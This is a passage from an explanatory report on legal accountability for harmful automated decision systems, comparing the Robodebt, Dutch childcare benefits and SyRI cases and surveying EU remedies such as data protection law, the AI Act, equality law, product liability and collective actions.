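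Some recipients won appeals early. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions of this kind, so other recipients couldn't cite them. When Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the judges little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, had help from Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded in her case that the debt was unlawful.

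The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. Some went without food, and some took their own lives. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

The 2021 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. The government paid about A$112 million in compensation, or less than A$175 for each of the 648,000 people in the class action. Justice Murphy wasn't convinced at the time that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe it was "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

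A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that Robodebt's income averaging didn't fit the law. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, notes that the 2021 class action settlement did not take account of the commission's findings. The claimants' lawyers appealed, and the government agreed to pay more. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral".

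The Federal Court approved the new robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment would be A$3,800. They can choose a fixed payment, which the lawyers expect to make between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, for which payments should begin in mid-2028. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who didn't register lost the right to claim. Someone the government had wrongly pursued for money might well have ignored another official-looking letter about debts.

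### What decided the outcomes

| | SyRI | Childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought the problem into the open | Civil society organisations | Parents, lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament | Recipients, legal aid lawyers and journalists |
| What individual appeals achieved | The court rejected the two individuals' claims | Little before October 2019 | Some wins, but the scheme continued |
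| What brought change | A judgment on the right to privacy | Publicity and parliamentary pressure, then new case law | A court case about how to calculate a debt |
| What victims received | No compensation | Usually at least €30,000 from the state | A$112 million, then a further A$475 million |

Rights law was decisive only in the SyRI case. In Australia, the decisive rule was a fairly technical one about fortnightly income, and the claimant didn't have to prove discrimination or a violation of privacy. A specific rule is often easier to enforce than a fundamental right. But a court can also read a specific rule so strictly that only parliament or the press is likely to help, as the Dutch parents' case shows.

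In the Robodebt case, the amount of compensation depended heavily on who could get the evidence. The class action settled before the royal commission obtained documents that helped the claimants get additional compensation worth four times the first amount. Few people can start a royal commission, which is an argument for making agencies keep and disclose records from the beginning.

Ethics frameworks had little influence on any of the three outcomes, partly because all three schemes began before most frameworks existed. But officials in both countries went ahead despite sound advice from their own lawyers, so a list of principles probably wouldn't have stopped them.

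### Legal routes in the EU now

A person harmed in the EU today has several routes to a remedy:

| Route | What she can get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Her data, corrections, an order to stop, compensation | She must prove damage, and what caused it |
| AI Act, Article 85 | An authority that takes note of her complaint | No right to a ruling or compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | No right to a different decision |
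| Equality law | Compensation and an end to the practice | She needs evidence about how the system treats groups |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensation from the manufacturer | It excludes discrimination and purely financial losses |

Under data protection law, an applicant can claim for distress as well as lost money. The Court of Justice has held that the damage doesn't have to be serious, but that a breach alone isn't enough. If an unlawful flag made her late with the rent, she could claim the late fee and perhaps something for the anxiety, but her lawyer might cost more than she would win.

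Equality law has the advantage of applying whether or not discrimination was intended. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Under EU equality law, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must prove that there was none. It can also defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Zuiderveen Borgesius considers this standard so open-ended that people often can't predict whether a practice is legal.

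The claimant's harder task is to obtain figures on how the system treats groups. She has no general right to them, although a court may hold a refusal to provide any information against an employer or agency. There is also unfair treatment that doesn't fall on a protected group. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out in his 2018 study for the Council of Europe that AI can sort people into new categories that don't correlate with protected characteristics. A city could give higher risk scores to people who have moved house often, and they might have no claim under equality law even if the scores were useless.

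The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. If triage software ranks a patient with heart attack symptoms as able to wait, and the delay damages her heart, she can sue the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. She must still prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused her injury, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove but it is likely. A defect is also presumed if the software breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such an injury, but not if the manufacturer only failed to follow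 an ethics framework.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover the welfare applicant's late rent. The patient also can't use it against the hospital just for using the software badly.

A patient seeking damages from a hospital for careless use of an AI system depends on national law, which usually requires her to show that the hospital was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such cases easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Neither the AI Act nor the new product rules give the patient a claim for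 damages against a careless deployer, although opponents of the directive considered it unnecessary alongside them.

An ethics framework can help her most in this kind of case. Her lawyer has to show what a careful hospital would have done. The lawyer could point out that the EU expert group's checklist has included questions about staff training and ways to stop a system since 2020. If the hospital had completed the checklist and knew that its nurses had only watched a ten-minute video, its own answers might be the best evidence against it. The hospital can use the same document to argue that it followed recognised guidance. A judge doesn't have to accept either argument, and would probably give more weight to medical standards or the hospital's own rules.

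The Dutch ruling on the mother's children suggests how outside texts can help define an unwritten duty of care. But the judges there used a treaty that binds the state, which is a much stronger basis than voluntary guidance.

### When nobody in particular is the victim

All these routes work best for a person with a measurable loss. If a bank's faulty model overcharges 50,000 customers by €20 each, the total is €1 million, but hardly anyone will sue over €20. People who are discouraged from protesting by police cameras have even less measurable harm to show a judge, and the two authors in the SyRI case failed for a similar reason.

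A representative action can solve the bank customers' problem. Under an EU directive from 2020, approved organisations such as consumer associations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice or to order refunds for everyone affected. They can enforce data protection law and the AI Act, among other laws. But the directive covers only traders who harm consumers. A city that pays welfare isn't acting as a trader, so welfare applicants need a national law that goes further. The Netherlands has had such a law since 2020. It lets organisations claim damages for a group in almost any civil case, including against the state.

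When a system harms an interest that everyone shares, an order to stop is much more useful than compensation. The organisations that challenged SyRI got something close to such an order. Their case took nearly two years, and the court awarded them €3,250.51 in costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers at fixed rates. The real cost was presumably far higher, so this route depends on organisations that have donors or lawyers who charge little.

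Public bodies can act even if no victim has hired a lawyer. EU directives that member states had to implement by June 2026 require equality bodies to be able to act in court, for example by bringing cases for victims or in their own name. Governments choose which of these powers to grant. Article 85 of the AI Act also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not they have been harmed. A resident who thinks the police are using banned live face recognition could complain without having been filmed herself. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act doesn't give her a right to a decision on it.

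Auditors can examine a system that nobody has complained about. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) assessed nine algorithms at nine government organisations against basic requirements it had developed with the government. Six failed at least one requirement. The auditors had chosen the nine partly for their risks, so the failure rate may not apply to government algorithms in general.

Some of the faults were basic. Six of the organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The identity data office couldn't check for itself whether its outsourced software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police didn't check for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen. A person whose photograph was rejected would have had little chance of discovering these faults.

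The responsible minister promised to work with the organisations on the problems, but van Schie and colleagues list the police system as still in use in 2023. In October 2024 the audit office published a broader survey, in which 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, and only about 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. The audit office can publish such findings and recommend improvements, but it can't order an agency to switch off a system.
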